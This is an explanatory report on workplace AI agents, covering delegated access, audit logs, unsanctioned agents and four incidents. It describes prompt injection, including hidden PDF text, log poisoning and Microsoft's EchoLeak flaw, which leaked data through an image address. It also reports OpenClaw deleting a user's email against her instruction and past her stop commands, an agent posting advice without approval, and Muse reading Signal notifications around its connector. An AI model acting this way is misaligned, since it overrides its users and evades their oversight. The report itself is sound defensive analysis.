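# Personal AI agents at work: accountability and oversight when software acts for an employee

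## What changes when an assistant acts instead of answering

A personal agent is an AI system that acts in a person's accounts and applications on their behalf, often while they are away. At work it may read an employee's mail, open the accounting software, write to a customer or delete a file. A chat assistant can run on the same model, but it only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. In *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, Keverenge (2026) describes how people first opened ChatGPT when they needed an answer, later gave it long jobs across apps and files, and can now leave an agent working after they close the chat.

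The products are new. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* announced an early one in July 2025. It worked on its own virtual computer, asked permission before consequential actions and let the user interrupt it or take over the browser. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, followed in late 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presented agents that a team shares and that run in the cloud, on a schedule if the team wants one. Grok Bot, which signs in as the employee, arrived in August 2026. Meta launched its assistant Muse on 8 September, and Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*. OpenAI launched what it calls "always-on agents" on 29 September, in *Introducing dots*.

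Dots reached many employers through a default setting. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces got access from 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out. An employer with such a workspace that does nothing therefore in effect permits its employees to have agents. Enabling access does not create any dots, and each member sets up their own, as Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026) reports from OpenAI's guidance for administrators. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to its Plus plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

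### Who is involved

The user is the employee the agent acts for. The employer is the organisation whose systems and data the agent accesses; the EU's AI Act calls it the deployer when it uses the agent under its own authority. The vendor supplies the agent and usually hosts it. An affected third party is anyone else affected by the agent's action, such as a customer who receives its message or a colleague whose meeting it moves.

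The interests of these people can conflict even when the agent works perfectly. Reynar (2026), whose company sells workplace automation, gives a hypothetical example in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*. A software supplier emails an office manager that an annual plan will renew on 1 November instead of 1 December. The office manager's agent may well flag the email to the office manager. But the head of operations had planned to reduce the number of licences before December, and the finance lead had put the cost in December's budget. Neither will hear of the change unless the office manager tells them. The agent has served its user well, but the employer may still pay for licences it meant to cancel.

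Oversight, monitoring and accountability are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Oversight is a person's ability to understand what an agent is doing and to allow it, stop it or correct it. Monitoring is watching and recording activity, whether or not anyone steps in. Accountability means that some person or organisation has to explain an outcome and bear the consequences. An employer can have any one of these without the others. A complete record that nobody opens until Monday is monitoring without oversight. If a manager reprimands an employee for an email that the agent sent and the employee never saw, there is accountability of a sort but no oversight.

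### From instruction to record

The technical core of an agent is a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, and observes the outcome, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. Software around the language model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actual operations and feeds the results back as new input. The harness can also include checkpoints where a person must approve before the loop continues. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean that an agent produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.

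For the purpose of working out who did what, it helps to stretch the loop into a longer chain: instruction, plan, access, action, record.

Most users never look at an agent's access. That access depends on a delegation, the grant of authority that lets an agent act for a user. In practice, a delegation takes one of two technical forms.

The tidier way to delegate access is with an authorisation token. The employee clicks "connect" next to a service such as the company's mail. The mail service shows a consent page listing the permissions the agent requests, and once the employee agrees, it issues the agent a long string of characters to present with every later request. The agent never receives the employee's password. The token keeps working, sometimes through automatic renewals, until it expires or someone revokes it. It also carries a scope, the set of actions and data that the delegation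 covers. Reading mail and sending it can be separate scopes. Security specialists want the scope to be as small as the job allows, a rule they call least privilege. Under this rule, an agent that only summarises the inbox should not have permission to send mail.

The other form is a signed-in browser. When a person logs in to a website, the site leaves a small file in the browser and treats every request that carries the file as coming from that person. An agent that operates the browser inherits that session. The website offers no consent page or list of scopes, so the agent can do whatever the employee could do there unless the vendor's software restricts it. This route is useful because many sites offer no token for outside software. OpenAI has been expanding it, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager.

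Even with tokens, the outer limit on an agent's access is usually the account, not the task. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, a connected account determines which information and actions a task can access. The notes also describe connections that a team owner can switch on once for everybody, so teammates don't need to link their own accounts. A colleague's task can then reach whatever the shared account can reach.

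The last link is the audit log, a record of a system's events that people keep so they can later reconstruct what happened. Mail servers, accounting packages and agent platforms each write their own log, but none of these logs was built to record everything an agent does across all these systems.

### One overdue invoice, handled twice

Suppose an employee at a small design firm wants help with a €4,800 invoice that is three weeks overdue. Last Tuesday the customer's finance manager called to ask for time until the end of the month, and the employee agreed, but nobody wrote it down.

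With a chat assistant, the employee types in the customer's name, the amount and the due date, and asks for a polite reminder. The model returns a draft that asks for payment by Friday. The employee reads it, remembers the phone call, changes Friday to the end of the month, pastes the text into an email and sends it. The employee makes every decision that has an effect outside the chat window, and can abandon the task by closing the window. The sent email remains as a record, and so does the conversation, which an employer on an enterprise plan can usually retrieve. Even chats that an employee has locked out of view stay in the message logs that OpenAI makes available to the organisation. If the email is wrong, few people would dispute that the employee sent it.

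Now the employee has an agent. At six in the evening, the employee makes a shorter request, "Please chase the overdue invoice and stay on top of it," and then goes home.

The employee decided to give that instruction, and the conversation log records it. But "stay on top of it" doesn't specify the steps, so the model generates a plan: find the invoice in the accounting system, check the inbox for any sign of payment, write to the customer, and set a follow-up. No person chooses these steps, and the employee can object to them only if the product displays the plan and the employee is looking. The plan might also be different on another night, since Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in the wording of a request and can lose track of a task as it grows longer. There is a record of the plan only if the vendor keeps one.

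No one has to decide about access that evening. The employee granted it weeks ago on a consent page, and the employer allowed it, actively or by default, when an administrator left the connection available. Either could have withdrawn it since. The mail service probably has a record of the original consent, but not of the first time the agent used that access to write to a customer about money.

At twenty to midnight the agent sends the email. It asks for payment by Friday, because the phone call left no trace in any system the agent can search. It then adds a calendar reminder and schedules a second, firmer message for the following week. The employee can pause a dot at any time, and OpenAI lets administrators suspend workspace agents. But at that hour the employee is asleep and the administrator has no reason to look.

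In the morning, the sent folder contains a message that appears to come from the employee. The mail server's log shows the employee's account, perhaps with the name of a connected application beside it if the agent used a token. If the agent used a signed-in browser, the log may show only an ordinary session from an unfamiliar network address. The vendor may have a history of the run, including the agent's searches and the documents it opened. Attribution means establishing from records whether a person or an agent performed an action and on whose instruction. It depends on matching these sources by time and content, and the employer directly controls only some of them. One remedy is to give the agent its own account or credential, called an agent identity, so that its actions appear under a separate name. Reynar reports that OpenAI is piloting "specialist dots" that work this way, for companies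 rather than individuals.

An approval prompt, which makes the agent ask before it acts, would have been a simpler change to the story and would have saved the customer's goodwill. OpenAI's announcement of workspace agents lists editing a spreadsheet, sending an email and adding a calendar event as sensitive steps for which a team can require such a prompt. With it switched on, the run would have stopped at twenty to midnight, and the employee would have seen the word "Friday" over breakfast, before the email went out. In OpenAI's launch example for dots, an early tester's dot detected that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved, as Reynar recounts. A human can therefore still check an agent's work, but the check becomes a setting that a team can turn on or off, and approving a finished email takes less attention than pasting and sending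 one.

### Why the missing check matters more for an agent

In the chat version, the employee who glanced at the draft could correct the grammar and apply a fact that no system held. That glance was also the last chance to catch a mistake before it had any effect. An employee can delete a calendar entry in the morning, but cannot recall an email that has reached another company's server, and an apology does not cancel it. Other actions can only sometimes be reversed: a deleted file may survive in a backup, and a bank may or may not return a payment.

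These errors also take longer to notice. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best in software engineering, where other programs can test the output and failures show up quickly, and struggle more where checking requires a qualified person's judgment. No such test exists for a reminder sent to a customer. If the reminder was a mistake, the first sign is likely to be an annoyed reply, and if the customer doesn't reply, the second reminder goes out on schedule.

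An agent can also have access to many systems at once. Keverenge reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. An accounts clerk may well have access to the mailbox, the customer list and a folder of salary data, but uses them one at a time and knows which of them a customer should never see. An agent can draw on all of them within one task. Each permission may look harmless on its consent page, but an agent that can both read confidential files and send mail to strangers could send them what it has read.

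Least privilege is the obvious answer, but it conflicts with the reason people want these products. When the user is not working with it, a dot uses read-only tools to search the connected apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. In OpenAI's consumer example, the agent notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. With a narrow scope, the agent would not have seen the receipt. The example also shows that the instruction, the first link in the chain, can be missing, since the user approved an action but never asked for the search that led to it. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the user's role differently, as giving dots goals and defining what they may do on their own. This does give users control, but it is looser than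 requesting a specific piece of work, and it makes it harder to establish afterwards on whose instruction the agent acted.

An agent that reads widely will also read text written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, where text in the material steers the agent as if it were an instruction from the user. This can happen because a language model receives the employee's request and the customer's documents as one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which words are the employee's instructions. Suppose that the customer's reply includes a PDF containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the past year's invoices to a certain address. A person wouldn't see it. A chat assistant summarising the PDF might produce an odd summary, but an agent with permission to send mail might forward the invoices. OpenAI states that its workspace agents have safeguards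 that "help" them stay with the user's instructions when they meet misleading content, which implies that the risk is reduced but not eliminated.

Memory means that an agent's actions can depend on things the employee said long before. A dot starts with what ChatGPT has stored about the user and learns how that person likes to work. If the employee once remarked that this customer responds only to firm letters, the remark may shape a letter months later, after the customer has hired a new finance manager. Chat assistants have memories too, but the employee reads their output before anyone else does. Because the instruction given that evening no longer fully explains the email, an investigator would also need to know what the agent had stored by then.

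The agent also works unattended. Reid and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, for the finding that failures by agents pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. Vendors provide ways to stop an agent, but stopping it only prevents later actions and does not recall emails it has already sent. OpenAI also lets tasks in ChatGPT start automatically when an event occurs. According to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, once an administrator withdraws that permission, the affected tasks cannot process new events and may pause at their next run. OpenAI leaves this setting off by default for enterprise customers, but it makes dots, which also work without a fresh request, available by default.

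The chat version is not necessarily the better way to run an office. Invoices go unchased because people are busy, and the employee who would have checked the draft carefully might never have got round to asking for one. People also send bad emails late in the day and leave no record of why. In the announcement of workspace agents, Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling says that one sales agent now does work that used to take each representative five or six hours a week. The vendor selected this testimonial, so it is weak evidence about the typical customer, but this kind of saving is plausible.

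An agent's run may leave a record of the searches it made, the documents it opened and the order in which it opened them, which is more than most employees could recall a month later. OpenAI lets enterprise administrators see each workspace agent's configuration, updates and runs. With that record, an employer may find an agent's mistaken email easier to explain than one that a tired employee wrote alone. But the employer gets the record only if it administers the product. If an employee connects a private agent to the work mailbox without asking, the run history stays with a vendor that has no obligation to the employer, and the employer has only the mailbox's sent folder.

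## Agents that employees bring to work without permission

By January 2026, employers were already worried about private agents with access to work accounts. That month, Jason Grad warned the 20 employees of his technology startup about an agent called Clawdbot in a late-night Slack message. He wrote that they had probably seen it trending on X and LinkedIn, but that it was "currently unvetted and high-risk for our environment", and he asked them to keep it off company hardware and away from accounts linked to work. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes the message from a February 2026 WIRED report.

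OpenClaw, originally called Clawdbot and then briefly MoltBot, is open-source software that people can install on their own computers, so an employee needed no purchase order or help from the IT department to get it. An unsanctioned agent is one that an employee connects to work accounts without the employer's approval. One of the two things Grad asked of his staff is much easier to enforce than the other, because a company can inspect its own laptops but not an employee's home computer. An agent on that home computer can open the work mailbox as soon as the employee gives it the password.

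An executive at Meta threatened to fire team members who ran OpenClaw on their regular work laptops, according to the same WIRED report. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a ban by Meta and other large technology companies. WIRED's account is narrower and closer to the source, so it is safer to rely on, but the OECD entry gives more of the reasons. One weakness let outsiders get past OpenClaw's login. Another, log poisoning, let them plant text in OpenClaw's logs, where the agent might later read it, making prompt injection possible.

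Palazzolo reports in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* that government agencies and state-owned companies in China warned employees against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Developers there were arguably keener on it than Western developers. By then OpenClaw had mass-deleted email from a Meta director's inbox, and Nvidia was among the companies working on safer versions to sell to businesses. Ma (2026) reports in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* that Meta's own agent, Muse, has since unnerved some of the company's employees with messages they had not requested.

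### How far the hosted agents have spread

Muse and dots are hosted agents, meaning they run mainly on the vendor's computers. They followed OpenClaw into companies in the autumn. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) cites telemetry from the security vendor Jazz showing that Muse touched corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% of companies in two weeks.

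Telemetry, the data that software collects automatically about activity on the systems it watches, has an advantage over a survey here because employees have little reason to tell a surveyor that they are breaking a rule. But Jazz sells software for preventing data loss, as *AI-powered DLP gets a second act with Jazz and CrowdStrike* (Villamil, 2026) describes, and alarm about unsanctioned agents is good for that business. Lorica gives neither the number of companies behind the percentages nor a definition of "touched", so an employee who pasted one paragraph of a contract into Muse may count the same as one who connected a whole mailbox. The percentages are also of companies, so a firm of 10,000 people where one employee tried Muse counts as much as a firm where half the sales team has an agent. The figures are better evidence that Muse spread quickly than that many people use it at work.

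The 18% figure for dots is even harder to interpret as a count of unsanctioned agents, because dots launched inside ChatGPT, which 85% of companies had already approved, according to Lorica. Some of the 18% may have had permission, and some employees may have assumed that permission for the chat assistant covered the agent too. There is less doubt about Muse, since an employee can sign up and connect a work account without an administrator's approval.

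Muse also kept spreading after a security flaw in its Mac app became public. On 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed the flaw, which let malicious software already on the computer capture the token that controls the agent. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the hijacked session in his demonstration revealed the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta fixed the app within a day, so employees who kept using Muse were not necessarily reckless, even if they had heard about the flaw.

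Surveys also suggest that unsanctioned use is common, though they usually cover AI tools of every kind. In one by Kiteworks, another company that sells data security, 65% of organisations had discovered employees using unapproved AI tools with sensitive company data. Of those organisations, 31% (about a fifth of all those surveyed) found personnel data going through the tools, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026).

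### Why the employer may see nothing

To have Muse handle work email, an employee opens the app on a private phone, picks the mail service and clicks "Allow" on the consent page. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) points out that no other step is needed if the employer lets staff approve outside apps themselves. Muse runs on a virtual machine, in effect a separate computer in Meta's cloud, which holds both the agent and the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). When Muse fetches a message, the request goes from Meta's servers to the mail provider's and may never cross the office network.

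Many employers rely on endpoint tools, which are programs on company computers that track which software runs and which files it opens. In this case there is nothing on a company computer for them to detect, and the agent's actions appear in the company's logs under the employee's name.

What an employer can find out about an agent depends on how the employee gave it access. If the employee clicked through a consent page, the agent normally appears in a list of connected applications, where an administrator can see it and cancel its access. An employee can instead give the agent an API key, a long code that a service issues so that a program can use it. Columbus notes that a key creates no such entry, so a security team has to check the records of key creation or the service's own logs. If the agent uses a password saved in its browser, the login looks like the employee's own. The Hacker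 News also describes Instinct, an agent that people use by text message after linking a Google, Apple or Facebook account.

The employee has a fuller record of the agent's work, because Muse shows each user what it has done and plans to do. Columbus found no equivalent for employers in Meta's launch documentation, which describes neither an administrator's console nor a way to export the history to the systems where security teams collect logs. After an incident, the employer would have to request the history from the employee who connected the agent without permission.

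Columbus also tried Muse. It wrote a row of data into a live Google Sheet in nine seconds, and Columbus used it to build a small app for tracking deals with seven plain-language prompts. The trial showed how easily an employee could set this up, but it didn't test whether a company's defences would have caught it, because the spreadsheet belonged to a personal account with no corporate systems attached.

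An OpenClaw agent on a work laptop is much easier to find because it has files on the disk and a running process that an endpoint tool can detect. An administrator can then remove it remotely. It is not necessarily the safer of the two, though. According to The Hacker News, a local agent can reach whatever its machine can, which on a work laptop may include the shared drives and every site where the employee is signed in. Detecting that OpenClaw was running also doesn't show whether the agent or the employee sent a particular email.

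The two kinds are already starting to overlap. In mid-September Meta released a Mac version of Muse that can read local files, messages, notes and calendars with the user's permission, and keeps running after the user closes its window. Dots can also work from a connected laptop. An endpoint tool might find the Muse app on a work Mac, but the app would provide little information about what the agent does in Meta's cloud.

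Employees can also build agents inside software that the company has approved. Agents in customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials and bypass both endpoint and identity controls, according to a report from the vendor Nudge Security, covered in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026).

### Company documents behind Muse's share links

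In October 2026 the security firm Claroc showed how outsiders could reach company material in an agent that the employer doesn't administer. Muse users could share a conversation by creating a link that never expired and opened for anyone who had it. Claroc found more than 6,800 of these links without any user sending it one.

The weakness was in how Muse built the addresses. Each shared page had its own hostname, the part of a web address that identifies a site, which Muse made from the conversation's title and a random code. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) explains how this exposed the conversations. When someone opens a link, the browser looks up the hostname in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Commercial archives collect these lookups so that investigators can trace fraud and attacks, and anyone with access can search them. As Claroc put it, "a hostname is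 not a secret". One query for Muse's domain returned a list of shared conversations, including their titles, so people with access to an archive could find the pages even if the random codes were too long to guess.

Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages. *Human Resources Director* reports that most were mundane, but one was a workplace's holiday calendar showing which weeks dozens of employees would be away that year, which would be useful to someone planning to impersonate a colleague. Another page held a job candidate's notes for a confidential call with an AI laboratory, including the laboratory's internal contact and the time of the meeting. *KIberblick* also lists a loan application and an internal revenue analysis prepared for a chief executive.

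Claroc described only six sensitive pages and had no evidence that anyone had misused them, so the 6,800 links can't all be counted as corporate leaks. The archive contained only links that somebody had opened, however, and the total number of shared pages may have been higher. People, not the agent, chose to publish the pages by pressing a share button. A chat assistant with the same button and the same addresses would have exposed the same documents, but an agent's pages are likely to contain more company material because it can collect that material from a connected mailbox or calendar without anyone uploading a file.

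Claroc reported the problem to Meta on 8 October and published its findings ten days later. Meta paused sharing while it considered how to make the links harder to discover. When researchers rechecked 40 pages, none opened, but the pages' addresses were still on record, according to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026). Since the addresses contained the titles, a revealing title stayed searchable after the document was no longer available.

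None of the exposed material came from a product that an employer had deployed. If the employers had administered the product, their IT staff might have been able to list the shared conversations and withdraw them. Instead, the employers had to wait for Meta to act or for the employee to remember making a link.

### Banning unsanctioned agents

Grad's warning shows the best argument for a ban. A company of 20 people could impose one that night with a single message, without first working out how the software behaved. A ban also makes it clear that employees don't have permission, so if one later connects OpenClaw to the customer database, nobody has to argue about whether the company's silence meant consent. It is ordinary caution for a law firm or a hospital, where one disclosure can do serious harm, to forbid an agent until someone has examined it.

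Compliance is harder to secure, especially on devices the employer doesn't own. Cloud Wars reports a survey in which 57% of companies said in 2025 that employees used personal devices to reach generative AI for work, up from 48% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of companies introducing controls specific to generative AI rose from 39% to 47%, though the survey doesn't show that the controls pushed people onto their own devices. The survey covers generative AI in general and predates Muse and dots, but it shows that many companies already had employees using personal devices for AI at work.

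A rule about office devices, like the one that Chinese agencies gave their staff, suits OpenClaw reasonably well, but an employee can follow it and still use a private phone to give a hosted agent the whole work mailbox. Grad's wording covers that case because it includes accounts, but he has no obvious way to notice a breach unless he also checks the accounts. If breaking a ban can lead to dismissal, employees also have a strong reason to keep quiet when they discover that an agent has sent something it shouldn't have, which is when the employer most needs to know.

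### Blocking the connections

Technical blocking applies to the account, whatever device the employee uses. An administrator can stop staff from approving outside apps themselves, so that anyone who clicks "Allow" gets a refusal or a form for requesting approval. This closes the easiest way for an agent to get access and leaves a record of who wanted one and for what. An employer can go further and accept sign-ins only from computers it manages, which would also stop an agent from signing in with the right password through a browser on a vendor's server.

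Each measure blocks only some of the routes. Switching off self-service consent does not stop agents that use API keys. Accepting only managed computers blocks agents that run in the cloud, but it also blocks employees who read mail on a private phone, and it may not stop an agent that works through the employee's work laptop. Even if all these connections are blocked, an employee can still save a spreadsheet and upload it to Muse by hand.

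The tools for catching such uploads are weak. In a survey by Netskope (2026), 88% of respondents could not tell personal AI accounts from corporate ones, and only 8% had controls that analyse the meaning of content. The rest rely on patterns such as a card number or the phrase "strictly confidential", which may not appear in an agent's summary of a document. Netskope sells security software and, like Jazz, has an interest in alarming numbers, but this limitation of pattern matching does not depend on its survey.

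Websites can block agents too. Amazon blocks Muse because the agent doesn't identify itself as a bot while browsing, according to The Hacker News. Amazon runs its own site and has enough engineers to do this. Most employers use mail and accounting software run by other companies, so they can block an agent only if that software lets them.

### Supplying an approved agent

A company that supplies an agent addresses the reason employees bring their own. Lorica hears of employees who want overdue invoices identified and incoming bug reports sorted, and who aren't waiting for IT approval. If the company offers an agent that does this, an employee gains little from risking a reprimand to use another. The employer gains a contract with the vendor and possibly a history of the agent's use that it can read. An unsigned article in The Hacker News makes this argument at length, comparing the situation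 to the years when staff began bringing their own phones to work, and recommends enabling safe use over blocking. The article reads like a security vendor's pitch, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

Vendors have noticed the demand. In September, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) announced access and network controls and an audit function for Grok Bot. Customers could also invite their whole organisation, including people without a paid seat, to use it free for two weeks. This is a quick way to replace unsanctioned agents with a sanctioned one, but it also gives agents with access to some data or systems to many people who had never thought of connecting one.

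There is little evidence yet that approving one product keeps employees from using others, and Jazz's figures hint that it doesn't. If Jazz's 85% and 39% cover the same companies, at least 24% of them had approved ChatGPT and still had Muse touching their data, because the two figures add up to 124%. This isn't a fair test of supplying an agent, since most of these companies used ChatGPT mainly as a chat assistant and dots appeared three weeks after Muse. But the overlap does suggest that employees who have an approved product will still use a different one when it does something they want.

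The approved agent also has to be worth using. In a nine-day experiment that Lorica cites, four agents monitored six websites, and none found much more than half of the new items. Cost is uncertain too. Companies planned to spend 1.9 times as much on AI as in the previous year but spent 4.7 times as much, according to figures Lorica cites from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. An agent that checks for overdue invoices every hour uses computing time even when every customer has paid.

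Even so, supplying an agent is the most promising of the three approaches for ordinary office work, provided that the employer stops employees from granting other agents access themselves at the same time. A ban alone makes sense for a few weeks while someone examines a new product, or for data that no outside agent should reach. Whatever the employer chooses, some employees will already have connected an agent, perhaps with an API key that no one is monitoring. The employer may not know about those connections, which is a good reason to let employees disconnect the agents and report them without punishment.

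## Four incidents in which an assistant departed from its user's wishes

An agent can do something nobody wanted even when the employer has approved it and connected it properly. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have public records detailed enough to trace them from the instruction to the repair, though each record has gaps.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. For weeks she had used OpenClaw on what she called a toy inbox, a small mailbox for testing, where it suggested emails to clear out and waited for her answer. In February 2026 she gave it access to her real inbox. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted on Willison's weblog, 2026).

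The agent ran on Yue's Mac mini while she followed it on her phone. It could search the mailbox and move messages to the trash, so apparently only her instruction kept it from deleting messages instead of just suggesting deletions. Her screenshot shows the agent searching the inbox and then running a command labelled "Nuclear option", which would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts that she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb" and killed every running process.

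By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who told an industry congress in Barcelona that Yue had lost her "entire inbox". The smaller figure fits better, because Yue interrupted the run. Mail services usually keep deleted messages for some weeks, so she may have been able to restore them, but neither article reports whether she did.

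Afterwards the agent acknowledged breaking her instruction and apologized. It also reported adding a hard rule to its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute."

### How an instruction can drop out of the context

Yue blamed compaction. A language model does not retain a conversation between steps, so the harness sends it the whole text again each time. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. When a session nears that limit, the harness has to leave something out. OpenClaw's documentation says that, by default, the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and keeps the recent messages as they are.

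Suppose that the window holds 200,000 tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and that an average email takes up 500. A toy inbox of 60 emails uses 30,000 tokens, so the model can still read the original instruction in full. About 400 emails fill the window, and a real inbox can hold thousands. The software then has to condense most of that text to a page or two. The summary might well keep the task, the list of mail to save and the progress so far, but omit a seven-word condition from the start of the session. The model would then see the request to clear the inbox without the instruction to wait.

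The harness stores the agent's permission to use the mailbox separately from the conversation, so compaction can remove the instruction that limited the agent and leave its ability to delete email intact. Yue's weeks of testing could not have revealed this problem if the toy inbox never filled the context window. She called her confidence in the test a "rookie mistake".

As a partial defence, OpenClaw can run a silent step before compaction in which the model saves lasting notes to disk. codepointer, in *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, explains that the software loads such notes automatically into later sessions, so the agent's new hard rule should reappear each time. But a model may fail to follow a rule in a file, and the same files can contain conflicting rules. Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find from her files, but said she might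 have missed one.

Compaction is therefore the most likely cause, but nobody has confirmed it. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that the public has no session logs, full transcript or postmortem from the developers. Compaction also doesn't readily explain the last three minutes, because Yue's stop messages were new and the software is supposed to keep recent messages. Perhaps the harness queued the stop messages until the current run finished, in which case the model never received them. According to CoClaw, OpenClaw's documentation lists "stop" and "that's enough" as phrases that interrupt an agent. An employer would want to know why this feature failed as much as why the deletions began.

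### Advice on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it, The Information reported. Meta confirmed to Axios that the agent posted its advice on the forum without an employee's approval. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, citing The Information, reports that another employee then acted on the advice, and employees gained access to sensitive company and customer information.

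Meta contained the exposure after two hours, according to *Meta Grapples With Rogue AI After Massive Internal Data Leak*. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a register of such failures kept by the software company Oso, records that Meta classified the exposure as a Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. Meta says it has no evidence that any employee looked at the data. Axios does not report what alerted Meta to the problem.

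This agent did not need access to the sensitive data to cause the exposure. Being able to post advice was enough, because a person with the authority to change the system acted on it. That person could have prevented the incident by checking the advice first, and the engineer could have prevented it if the agent had shown a draft.

According to Oso, the engineer later proposed that agents be required to ask before acting for someone and that the forum label AI-generated posts more clearly. Clearer labels would help readers who mistake an agent's post for a colleague's considered opinion. They would do less for readers who know an agent wrote the post and trust it anyway, which is reasonable if the agent's earlier answers were good.

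### EchoLeak and the email nobody had to open

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, documents and chats. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it disclose some of that material by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the message. The researchers named this prompt injection flaw EchoLeak.

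The attack began with an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained text meant for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a normal question about work, Copilot's search could retrieve the email along with confidential documents. The planted text would then lead the model to put some of the confidential material in the web address of an image. When the software displayed the answer, it would try to load the image, and that request would send the material to the attacker's server.

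Copilot was working here as a chat assistant. It sent no email and deleted no files, and an employee was there to read its answer. But the data would have left the company as soon as the answer appeared, before the employee had read it. Having a person check an assistant's output protects the company only if displaying the output has no effect of its own.

The employee had given a harmless instruction and could not have known that anything was wrong. The employer could have limited what Copilot searched, but only Microsoft could repair the flaw. Aim Security reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of it in June. Microsoft said it had found no sign of anyone using the flaw against a customer, so EchoLeak shows only what an attacker could have done.

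### Muse's messages to Meta's staff

A Meta employee had been getting updates on fishing weather and tides from Muse, Meta's AI agent. In November 2026, one update also gave his Capital One balance as $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance as $5,899.57. He had never discussed banking with Muse or given it a bank account, and he told colleagues he feared he was seeing someone else's money. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports the case for Reuters, which reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour by the agent. Other employees described messages about a childcare request they had not made and orders they had not placed.

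Meta says Muse made many of these things up. A member of its Superintelligence team told colleagues that the agent appeared to be hallucinating, or presenting false statements as facts. Ma recounts that he traced this to built-in prompts that Meta uses to engage people between sessions. The hallucinations leaned towards "the most uncomfortable topics", he wrote, and some users had received updates on Bitcoin balances. A Meta spokesperson called the examples isolated and said the company had already dealt with many of the suspected mix-ups.

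The explanation is plausible because a model prompted to start a conversation when there is no news to report can generate a bank balance as easily as a tide time. The exact cents are no evidence that the balance was real. But Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the figures or taken them from other people's accounts. Ma's article treats the hallucinations as confirmed without naming who confirmed them, so Reuters' more cautious version is safer to rely on.

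If Meta is right, the instruction behind these messages came from the vendor. The employee had asked about fishing, and neither he nor an employer would have known about the built-in prompt. The employee could ignore the messages or disconnect the agent, but only Meta could change the prompt.

Another employee's complaint is harder to explain as invention. On her personal phone, Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. She had not knowingly given Muse access to Signal. A colleague then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. End-to-end encryption prevents others from reading a message on its way to the recipient's phone, but the phone then decrypts it and may show the text in a notification, which any app with that permission can read.

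Reuters tested Muse's access to Signal messages with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. When testers asked for the messages, Muse retrieved them on an Android phone through notifications, and on an Apple laptop by combining screenshots with accessibility settings. In both cases it bypassed the "Connector" tool that Meta provides for linking apps. The tests show that Muse could access the messages, but not how often it brings them up unasked, because the testers requested them.

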